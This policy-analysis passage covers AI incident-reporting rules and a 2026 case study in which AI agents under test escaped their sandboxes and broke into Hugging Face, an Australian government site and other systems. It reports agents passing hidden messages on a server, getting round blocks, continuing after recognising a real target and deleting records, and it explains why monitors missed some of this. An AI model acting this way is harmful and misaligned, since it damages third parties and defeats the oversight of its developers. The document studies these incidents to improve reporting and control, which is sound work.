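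Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of material. A release is in Tier 1 if, for example, it kills someone, injures a worker badly enough to miss work, or exceeds a set quantity within an hour. Tier 2 covers releases with less serious consequences. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a process that goes outside its safe limits or triggers an automatic shutdown. Tier 4 measures how well the site manages safety, for instance by counting overdue inspections and unfinished repairs. The higher-numbered tiers contain far more events, so trends appear in them long before a site has had enough serious accidents to reveal one.

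Companies normally publish figures only for Tiers 1 and 2. They keep Tiers 3 and 4 for their own use, partly because sites define those measures differently. The standard is therefore a good model for classifying near misses, but not a precedent for sending them all to a government.

The following table sketches an AI version. It is only an illustration, and its deadlines are borrowed loosely from the AI laws.

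| Tier | Illustrative AI event | Illustrative duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model causes or materially contributes to death, serious injury or major damage | Report within 24 hours |
| 2 | A model or an intruder crosses a security boundary, or weights leave the company, without severe harm | Report within 72 hours |
| 3 | An attempted crossing gets past at least one safeguard before another stops it | Report within 15 days |
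| 4 | The first safeguard stops an attempt; monitoring fails briefly; repairs are overdue | Send monthly totals |

The line between Tiers 3 and 4 is the hardest to draw. A developer with one strong barrier would have few Tier 3 events, because an attempt would either fail at once or succeed, while a developer with five weaker barriers might have hundreds. The authority would need to know how each developer had arranged its barriers before comparing their numbers.

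### What each trigger would catch

An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake in choosing between these approaches. Suppose that ten developers between them have two severe harms in a year, 60 boundary crossings that cause no severe harm, and 12,000 blocked attempts. Call an event a warning if it reveals a weakness that could cause a severe harm later. Both harms, half of the crossings and 1 percent of the blocked attempts are warnings:

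2 + 30 + 120 = 152

Suppose also that 300 of the blocked attempts got past at least one safeguard, including 90 of the 120 warnings. Under the tiered trigger, developers report these 300 individually, along with the harms and crossings. They report the remaining 11,700 as monthly totals, so ten companies file 120 summaries a year.

| Trigger | Reports a year | Warnings reported | Warnings missed |
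|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | 2 | 2 | 150 |
| Precursor, crossings only | 62 | 32 | 120 |
| Precursor, including blocked attempts | 12,062 | 152 | 0 |
| Tiered | 362, plus 120 summaries | 122 | 30 |

The broad precursor trigger misses nothing on paper. But suppose that the authority's staff can read only 500 documents properly in a year. They would sensibly start with the 62 harms and crossings, leaving time for 438 of the 12,000 blocked attempts. If they chose those at random, they would expect to find about four of the 120 warnings:

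120 × 438 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 4.4

Under the broad trigger, companies would submit 25 times as much paperwork as under the tiered trigger, but the authority would find about 36 warnings and miss 116. Under the tiered trigger, it would receive 482 documents, could read them all and would find 122 warnings.

This result assumes that getting past a safeguard is a good sign that an attempt matters. If the 300 attempts contained only 30 of the 120 warnings, the tiered trigger would find 62 warnings instead of 122. That is still more than the broad trigger would find, but the authority would miss most of the warnings. The result also assumes that officials would choose among blocked attempts at random. If software could put 80 percent of the warnings among the 438 that they read, the broad trigger would find 128, slightly more than the tiered trigger. The case for collecting everything therefore gets stronger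 as automatic sorting improves, although the authority would have to store a great deal of sensitive material securely.

The number of blocked attempts also depends on what counts as a separate attempt. If an AI agent tries the same closed connection 10,000 times overnight, that could count as one event or 10,000. A law that used this measure would need a rule for grouping attempts, perhaps by counting each method once per test run. Without such a rule, a company could make its figures look better or worse by changing how its software logs attempts.

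A harm-based trigger works even less well if severe harms are rarer than in the example. If they occurred at random about once every five years, the chance of a year without any would be e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. The authority would receive no reports in most years, and in those years it could not tell whether developers had safe models or were having 60 near misses a year.

### Voluntary channels or a legal duty for near misses

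The main companies would rather share near misses voluntarily. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out this view in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum accepts that lesser events may matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels are generally better for finding and analysing them. It would reserve formal reports for events that meet precise thresholds or categories of harm.

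The Forum published this in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Representative Houchin argued that a model breaking out of its developer's testing environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In line with this view, Moran's bill requires reports of attempts to evade oversight.

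The Forum's first concern is that overly broad definitions could produce so many reports that the authority would overlook the serious ones. The invented example supports this concern, as does the experience of health services that received more reports than they could use. But it is a much stronger objection to reporting every blocked attempt individually than to a duty to report crossings, which added only 60 reports a year in the example. The Forum also groups near misses with anomalies and false positives, although a model entering another company's server by mistake is very different from a false alarm.

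It also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they lead to hasty and unreliable reports. This is right, and is a reason to separate the first notice from the analysis. For example, a company can report that a model reached an outside server well before it can explain why. The EU's Code separates the two through interim and final reports, and Moran's bill would allow a company to file early and add information later.

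The Forum's stronger argument is that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Before the Washington collision, a voluntary system had collected thousands of reports of near misses, and the failure was in analysing them. Legal duties do not guarantee candour, since American hospitals did not report most of the recorded harms that they were required to report.

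The Danish air traffic scheme suggests that people can report candidly even when reporting is mandatory, but it protected individuals from punishment. A company has other reasons to keep quiet, such as its reputation with customers and investors, and a legislature cannot remove those. Keeping reports confidential would partly address this problem, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act somewhat restrict access to reports.

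The Forum is particularly worried that a company could trigger a reporting duty by taking part in voluntary sharing. This could easily happen under a reasonable-belief test, because a message warning other developers about an escape would be good evidence that the company believed the escape had happened. Companies might then stop sending such messages. A legislature could reduce the problem by barring the authority from using shared messages to prove that a company reported late. A company that had already reported on time would face little risk from these messages.

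Commercial incentives are the biggest weakness of the voluntary approach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reporting a near miss costs a developer $2 million in staff time, delay and help to its competitors. The lesson is worth $500,000 to the developer and $1 million to each of nine others. The report is therefore worth $9.5 million in total, but the developer loses $1.5 million by sending it. If all ten had to report, each would pay for its own reports and benefit from the other nine's. A voluntary agreement can achieve this only if its members trust one another to keep to it, and no member can easily tell when another has failed to report.

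Companies have better incentives to share some kinds of information. For example, a company that discovers a trick for getting past safeguards that several companies use can warn the others without embarrassing anyone. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its examples of vulnerabilities and threats mostly involve outsiders attacking or manipulating a model. A company has much less to gain from telling its competitors about its own mistakes, such as leaving a sandbox connected to the internet for a week without noticing.

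The agreement also began as an exchange among the Forum's members, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share suitable information with governments. A developer outside the Forum, such as xAI, would not receive a warning through this exchange, nor would the owner of a server that a model might break into next.

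## How the 2026 break-ins by AI agents tested the rules

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The break-ins do not seem to have injured anyone, and the developers discovered most of them weeks or months later. These incidents were the first serious test of the Californian and European rules, the only ones yet in force.

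### Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack, so it turned off some of their safeguards and gave them a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The test computers were not supposed to have internet access. But they could download software through an internal server that was online, and the agents found a way to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes signs of trouble dating back to May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security problem on the same server did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

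OpenAI describes another missed chance in its technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the server to communicate and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

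Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to their exercises broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but none of this improved their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board during the break-in were among those 198.

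Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own network, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July and also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. In later updates to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other online services during the attack and that it was notifying the services' owners.

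### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three break-ins, the earliest in April. On 27 July, it notified the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July without mentioning any notice to authorities.

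Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open, so Claude did not need to break out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. A third model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

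The review missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's first search had left out some tests that turned out to have internet access, and the company found them in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. The September account also stated that Opus 4.7 had deleted records in the system it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.

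Anthropic's quick first account was useful to other developers, but an authority that treated it as final would have been wrong about both the damage and the cause. This is a good argument for requiring follow-up reports. The EU's Code requires them, but SB 53 does not.

Outside testers can have the same trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. In one of the Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, this time through a connection the testers had deliberately provided.

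### The cases that emerged in September

OpenAI also searched its records and found that on 18 June an agent had broken into the website of Services Australia, the government agency that runs Australia's Medicare health scheme. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the blocks and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

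OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and notified Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the whole delay at 84 days. OpenAI emailed the notice to the agency's ordinary mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

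The Australian government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released by parliament to show that nobody at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email for nearly 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then publicly criticised OpenAI, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported on 24 September.

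Another case became public only because outsiders found it. On 11 September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

| Case | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Notice to an authority | Public disclosure |
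|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two of three | None mentioned in the July account | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By September | Unclear | September |
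| Medicare website (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | Services Australia told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September | By 24 September |
| RubyGems (OpenAI, disputed) | May | Unclear | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 11 September, by outside researchers |

Hugging Face was the only victim to discover the break-in without the developer's help. Within three days of finding the April-to-July incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it had harmed, while OpenAI took 30 days to tell Services Australia. OpenAI had billions of runs to search and probably many more cases to check, but Anthropic's example suggests that developers can send a first notice before they finish investigating.

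On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, which did not include the Medicare case. Under the framework, OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense if the victim has not yet fixed the weakness, since the details would help other attackers, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

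### How the laws applied to these cases

California did not require a report about the Hugging Face incident, which the state said did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its agents for days, but the law's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. The damage was also far from catastrophic.

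The law's deception category, which does not require injury, more arguably applies. Agents had passed messages to one another in folder names, and OpenAI's responders had not understood what the agents were doing. But it is unclear whether the agents meant to hide from OpenAI or just used the only channel they had. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Anthropic cases fit this category even less well, because Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done.

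The same reasoning excludes the Medicare break-in, so California's law probably would not have required a report on any of these cases. Senator Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. New York's law, which takes effect in January, has similar categories and would probably give the same result. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would be more likely to cover the Hugging Face case, since it counts any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt.

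The lack of a California report made little difference to how soon people learned about the Hugging Face break-in. If the incident had qualified for reporting and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced it publicly. The gap in the law matters more for incidents that the victim has not noticed.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report was due by 25 July.

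The EU may not hear about the next case, partly because the Act's duties are tied to models on the European market, whereas these break-ins happened in tests. OpenAI said that an internal research model, never intended for release, had driven most of the Hugging Face attack. But a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the reporting duty did not apply. Anthropic might argue something similar, since all four of its incidents occurred in the kind of test it runs before releasing a model.

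A rule that worked this way would leave out the testing stage, when developers often run their most capable models with safeguards turned off.

The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but also leaves some room for argument about how serious they must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a European Commission spokesperson confirming on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

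OpenAI may have had nothing serious to report if its account of RubyGems is right. Even if the researchers are right that the agents tried to attack a service many programmers depend on, the attempt might fall outside a law concerned mainly with harm. In both cases, OpenAI was the first to decide whether its own conduct was reportable, and the authority depended on outsiders to learn that there was a decision to question.

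To make companies less afraid of reporting, the Commission's template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains. In early September the Commission had also urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

The Commission has since told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by 14 October. It also reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests.

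### Whether better standards would have prevented them

Anthropic's incidents were easier to prevent. The internet connection was open before each test started, so an engineer could have found it by trying to load an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A standard requiring this check would have added little work, but it would also have needed to cover the outside companies that build tests for developers.

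An isolation standard would have been less likely to stop the agents at OpenAI, because they used software flaws that nobody had known about and that an inspector could not have checked for. However, an inspector could have asked why computers running hacking tests depended on a server connected to the internet, especially after agents had already got out through it in May. After the attack, OpenAI stopped using the server in that part of its research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections.

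This suggests that stricter isolation was possible before July. However, OpenAI said in its first announcement that it was applying strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A company therefore has a commercial reason to delay such controls unless its rivals must adopt them too.

OpenAI's staff and tools had noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, so a standard that only required monitoring might have changed very little. To be effective, it would also have needed to specify who must be told about an alert, and to require the company to stop a test until somebody had explained how an agent got past a barrier. In October, METR found that OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents was incomplete.

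Both companies have since tested whether their newer safeguards would have caught the break-ins. OpenAI ran the review system from its commercial products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents. But a separate set of Anthropic monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors treated the attack as having no real consequences.

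These tests are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because the developers already knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors it ran on older records. Staging a new kind of escape without warning would be a harder test.

Few regulators would have thought to write a rule about unsolvable exercises. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they took greater risks the longer they spent on exercises that seemed impossible. A developer could reduce the danger by giving agents an acceptable way to abandon a task. This example supports letting companies choose their own safety methods, but OpenAI recognised the danger only after its agents had attacked somebody.

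### What an earlier report could have changed

If a precursor trigger had given OpenAI 72 hours to report once someone reasonably believed that an agent had crossed a security boundary, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May sighting by about 29 May, the alert of 27 June by 30 June, and the compromised server of 5 July by 8 July. All three deadlines fall before the agents entered Hugging Face.

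An authority that received the June report would have had ten days to ask why the test was still running, and might also have asked what else the agents had done online. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents in training runs had used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but it would have been a good reason to warn Hugging Face.

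This is optimistic, because the staff on call on 27 June thought that the test could safely continue, so they might not have thought the event reportable either. A reporting rule that listed "an agent reaches an outside network" as a trigger would have made that decision much easier. The authority would also have needed someone able to understand the report and willing to challenge the company within days. Services Australia, which was dealing with a real intrusion, took five days to confirm that the weakness existed.

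The Medicare case shows more precisely what each layer could contribute. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in and another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia, a total delay of 84 days.

| Change in the rules | Days from break-in to notice |
|---|---|
| No change | 84 |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | 57 |
| Monitoring that catches the break-in the same day, with no deadline for notice | 30 |
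| Both | 3 |

Monitoring alone would have saved more time than the reporting deadline alone, but Australia would still have waited a month. The difference is larger for Anthropic, which notified its victims within three days of discovering the first three incidents. A 72-hour deadline would have saved almost no time there, while same-day detection could have brought the earliest notice forward by around three months.

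The figures are based on the assumption that the report would go to the victim, but SB 53 and the EU's Article 55 require developers to report to the authorities, who may be on a different continent from the organisation whose computers an agent has entered. California's Office of Emergency Services could pass a warning on, but the reporting duty itself would not have obliged OpenAI to contact Canberra.

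### How much these cases can prove

In the Hugging Face case, an agent broke out of a test and attacked a third party, so this risk is no longer only theoretical. The case also showed that California's trigger does not cover every serious loss of control.

The cases are very weak evidence of how often such break-ins happen. Anthropic's first review found six offending runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The wider search brought the total to seven runs in roughly 481 million records, or one in 69 million. Neither figure measures how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has a hacking exercise and an open connection. Most of the 481 million records did not involve that combination, so the rate when both are present must be far higher than one in 69 million.

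Anthropic's four cases are also closer to one repeated failure than to four separate pieces of evidence, because all of them occurred in tests built by the same outside company, and in each the connection had been left open by mistake. The search that found most of them began only because OpenAI had published its own case, so the cluster partly reflects when people started looking.

For the same reason, it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most dangerous developers. A company that keeps poor records, or never searches them, would have nothing to disclose. Comparing developers would require each of them to search similar records with similar care.

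Both companies were subject to SB 53 and had signed the EU's Code when the break-ins happened, so the existing organisational standards were not enough to prevent them. The standards may still have helped, because nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without them. The EU's rules were also not yet backed by enforcement, which could not begin until August. A stricter isolation rule might not have stopped the agents, since they found new ways round OpenAI's barriers within a day of the barriers being repaired.

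### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's proposal

A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued the company on 16 November.

In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about it. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business conduct, and wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. The state also alleges that OpenAI created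 a public nuisance. It is therefore using ordinary law to challenge safety practices after an event that its specialised AI law did not require the company to report.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number is hard to interpret without a definition of an incident, since it might include many trivial events. The attorney general's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

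OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. It said that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. This supports the claim that the company missed warnings, but does not by itself establish that the people who approved the July tests knew the agents could reach the outside world, which matters for the allegation that the company acted knowingly.

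The lawsuit could make developers more careful with their tests, but also less candid. OpenAI published a long account of its own mistakes, and a prosecutor can now quote from it, so another company's lawyers may recommend a shorter one. That risk is smaller where a victim has already gone public, as Hugging Face had, and greater for break-ins like the one in Australia, which might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had said nothing.

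OpenAI had itself asked California for stricter rules in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

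Engadget calls this a reversal and says that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but SB 53 dates from 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully describes a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to be harmonised with federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

The proposal is sensible, and OpenAI had reason to know what was missing. Monitoring during training might have drawn attention to the message board in May, and stronger internal barriers might have kept the agents off the internet. But both measures are organisational standards, and neither would remove the injury condition from SB 53's reporting trigger. A developer could adopt both, detect another break-in like the one at Hugging Face within minutes, and still not have to report it to California.

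## How standards and reports could work together

OpenAI's proposed amendment would strengthen monitoring without changing what triggers a report. A legislature could make the opposite mistake by widening the reporting duty but leaving monitoring to the companies. Even companies that reported honestly would then report only the few escapes they happened to notice.

### What each layer needs from the other

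A developer's records also limit what it can report. Anthropic could find its January break-in in August because it still had the records. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, the break-in would probably have stayed unknown, whatever the law said about reporting. A standard can set how long a company keeps its logs, what they cover and who must check alerts.

Regulators need incident reports because they can't tell from a safety plan which measures work. Suppose three developers report escapes through software servers connected to the internet. The standard is inadequate if all three had isolated their sandboxes exactly as it required, but if they had all ignored it, the standard may be good and the state has an enforcement problem. An authority can tell these cases apart only if each report includes the safeguards in place and whether the company had followed its own framework, neither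 of which SB 53 requires.

The value of a report to other companies depends on how fast the authority acts on it. Suppose that ten developers share a weakness, and that each has a 5 percent chance per month of an escape through it. After the first escape, nine are still exposed. If the authority needs *T* months to find the cause and get it fixed everywhere, the expected number of other developers that suffer an escape in the meantime is

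9 × (1 − 0.95^*T*)

This comes to 0.9 developers if the process takes two months and 4.1 if it takes a year. If it takes five years, as long as American nuclear regulators took to write new fire rules after Browns Ferry, the figure is 8.6, so nearly every developer has learned the lesson from an incident of its own.

A low capture rate does similar damage. Suppose developers report only 21 percent of escapes, as in the earlier invented example, and quietly repair their own sandboxes after the rest. On average, about four of the ten developers would have had an escape by the time the authority received its first report, and in about one case in ten, it would never receive a report.

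### One incident, from detection to a new rule

Ortega proposes an incident regime that links standards and reporting unusually closely. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument backed by test results that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that document. The company's own safety argument, which is a kind of organisational standard, would therefore determine which events it had to report.

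Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack on the electricity grid. A developer has argued that its model could help with a cyberattack but that its safeguards would stop anyone from getting that help. It then discovers that someone has got round the safeguards and used the model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees. Its claim about the safeguards now looks false, so the developer calls the agency's emergency line six hours after the discovery, within the proposed 24-hour limit. The agency warns the grid and passes the attacker's details to the police.

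Twenty days after the report, when the danger is over, the agency investigates the cause. It gets the complete record of the attacker's prompts and the model's answers, along with some access to the model. It finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past a filter, which is a smaller model that screens requests and answers. The agency then changes its rules to require developers that had not considered this kind of attack to add it to their security cases, and all developers to test their filters against examples built from the incident before they release another model.

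Ortega's story ends there, with similar attacks prevented, but the agency should also check that developers have made the change. In Michigan, when inspectors visited after a worker was admitted to hospital, they found the hazard still present in more than half of their visits. An inspector could run the new test at every developer, including those that had reported nothing. If filters failed at four companies out of ten, the agency would know that the weakness was common and that the instruction alone had not been enough. If none failed in several rounds, the agency could consider dropping the test, which matters because safety rules tend to accumulate.

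A vague framework benefits a company under SB 53 because it is hard to break. Under Ortega's regime, a broad claim such as "this model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk" would cover many more events than a narrow one, because almost any serious misuse would weaken it. Companies would therefore want to make as few claims as possible. Ortega accepts this and suggests letting the agency review the cases before release to make sure they include some broad claims.

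More seriously, the proposal covers only models already available to the public. It would not have covered break-ins by unreleased models under test, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write their security cases earlier.

### Where the loop breaks

Ortega leaves open whether an agency would have the technical ability to do any of this. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. The draft bill it describes, released in June 2026, would have authorised the center and allowed it $100 million a year for three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues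 that a compulsory review before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. An overstretched agency would have to either delay every model or approve some without reviewing them properly.

Even a well-staffed authority can fail to use the reports it receives, as the FAA did before the Washington collision. Legislation can at least make someone responsible for responding. When the NTSB sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must formally reply within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it. The department can still refuse or take years to act. But an AI regulator required to explain in writing why it had left a standard unchanged after three similar incidents would find it harder to overlook them.

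Combining standards with incident reporting makes companies more afraid of incriminating themselves. If a developer commits in its framework to an isolated sandbox, a report that a model escaped may also be evidence that the developer broke its framework. American companies, unlike individuals, cannot invoke the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, so a state can compel the report, but it can't as easily ensure that a company loses less by reporting an incident than by hiding it.

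Let *F* be the fine for the original breach, *S* the additional fine for concealing it, and *p* the chance that the state finds out anyway. A company that reports pays *F*, and one that keeps quiet expects to pay *p*(*F* + *S*). Considering only the fines, it will report if

*F* < *p*(*F* + *S*)

SB 53 caps the fine for a breach and the fine for concealing it at $1 million each. If the state imposed both maximums, reporting would cost a company less on average than concealment only if the chance of discovery was above one half. The chance is surely lower for an escape that the victim hasn't noticed. If it were one in five, the fine for concealment would have to be more than four times the fine for the breach. Alternatively, the state could cut the fine for the breach by three-quarters for companies that reported promptly, and reporting would then cost less whenever the chance of discovery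 exceeded one in eight.

Daily penalties have a similar effect. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version of that federal bill. If a court also counted each day the breach went unreported, a company that hid a one-day breach for 30 days could owe $31 million, and reporting would be cheaper on average even if the chance of discovery were only 4 percent. None of these measures removes the risk of a lawsuit, which may worry a large developer more than a fine.

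### Programmes that combined rules with feedback

The best evidence for combining standards with regular reports comes from intensive care units in Michigan. Patients in these units often need a central line, a tube into a large vein that can carry bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a programme built on five rules: wash hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and take out lines the patient no longer needs. Staff used a checklist and could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Hospitals counted infections, and each unit regularly received its own results.

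Across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66 percent reduction.

These effects are very large, but the study had no comparison group and could not separate the effect of the five rules from that of the feedback and training that came with them. Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues (2011) later compared deaths among older intensive-care patients in Michigan and the surrounding region. By 13 to 22 months after the programme, the odds of death had fallen by 24 percent in Michigan and 16 percent in the surrounding region. Michigan improved more, but much of its fall in deaths would probably have happened without the programme.

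England then tried to repeat the result in a national programme, Matching Michigan, which brought units in group by group. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, report data from 215 of the country's 223 intensive care units. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of catheter use over 20 months. But the decline did not speed up after the programme trained staff, and infections patients acquired before reaching intensive care fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections, so the programme may have had little left to add.

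The English programme also had problems with its reports. *What Counts?* (Dixon-Woods et al., 2012), a study that observed participating units, found that they collected and classified blood samples differently, mostly without intending to cheat. A unit that took more samples could find more infections. If AI developers counted escapes as inconsistently, a regulator might tighten the rules for the company with the best monitoring.

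American aviation has run a combined programme for longer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry set up in the late 1990s, studies accidents, agrees on safety measures and tracks whether airlines adopt them. Since 2007 it has also used a programme that pools flight recordings and voluntary reports from many airlines. An early priority was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA also made this equipment compulsory. The FAA says that the team's work, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, reduced the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008.

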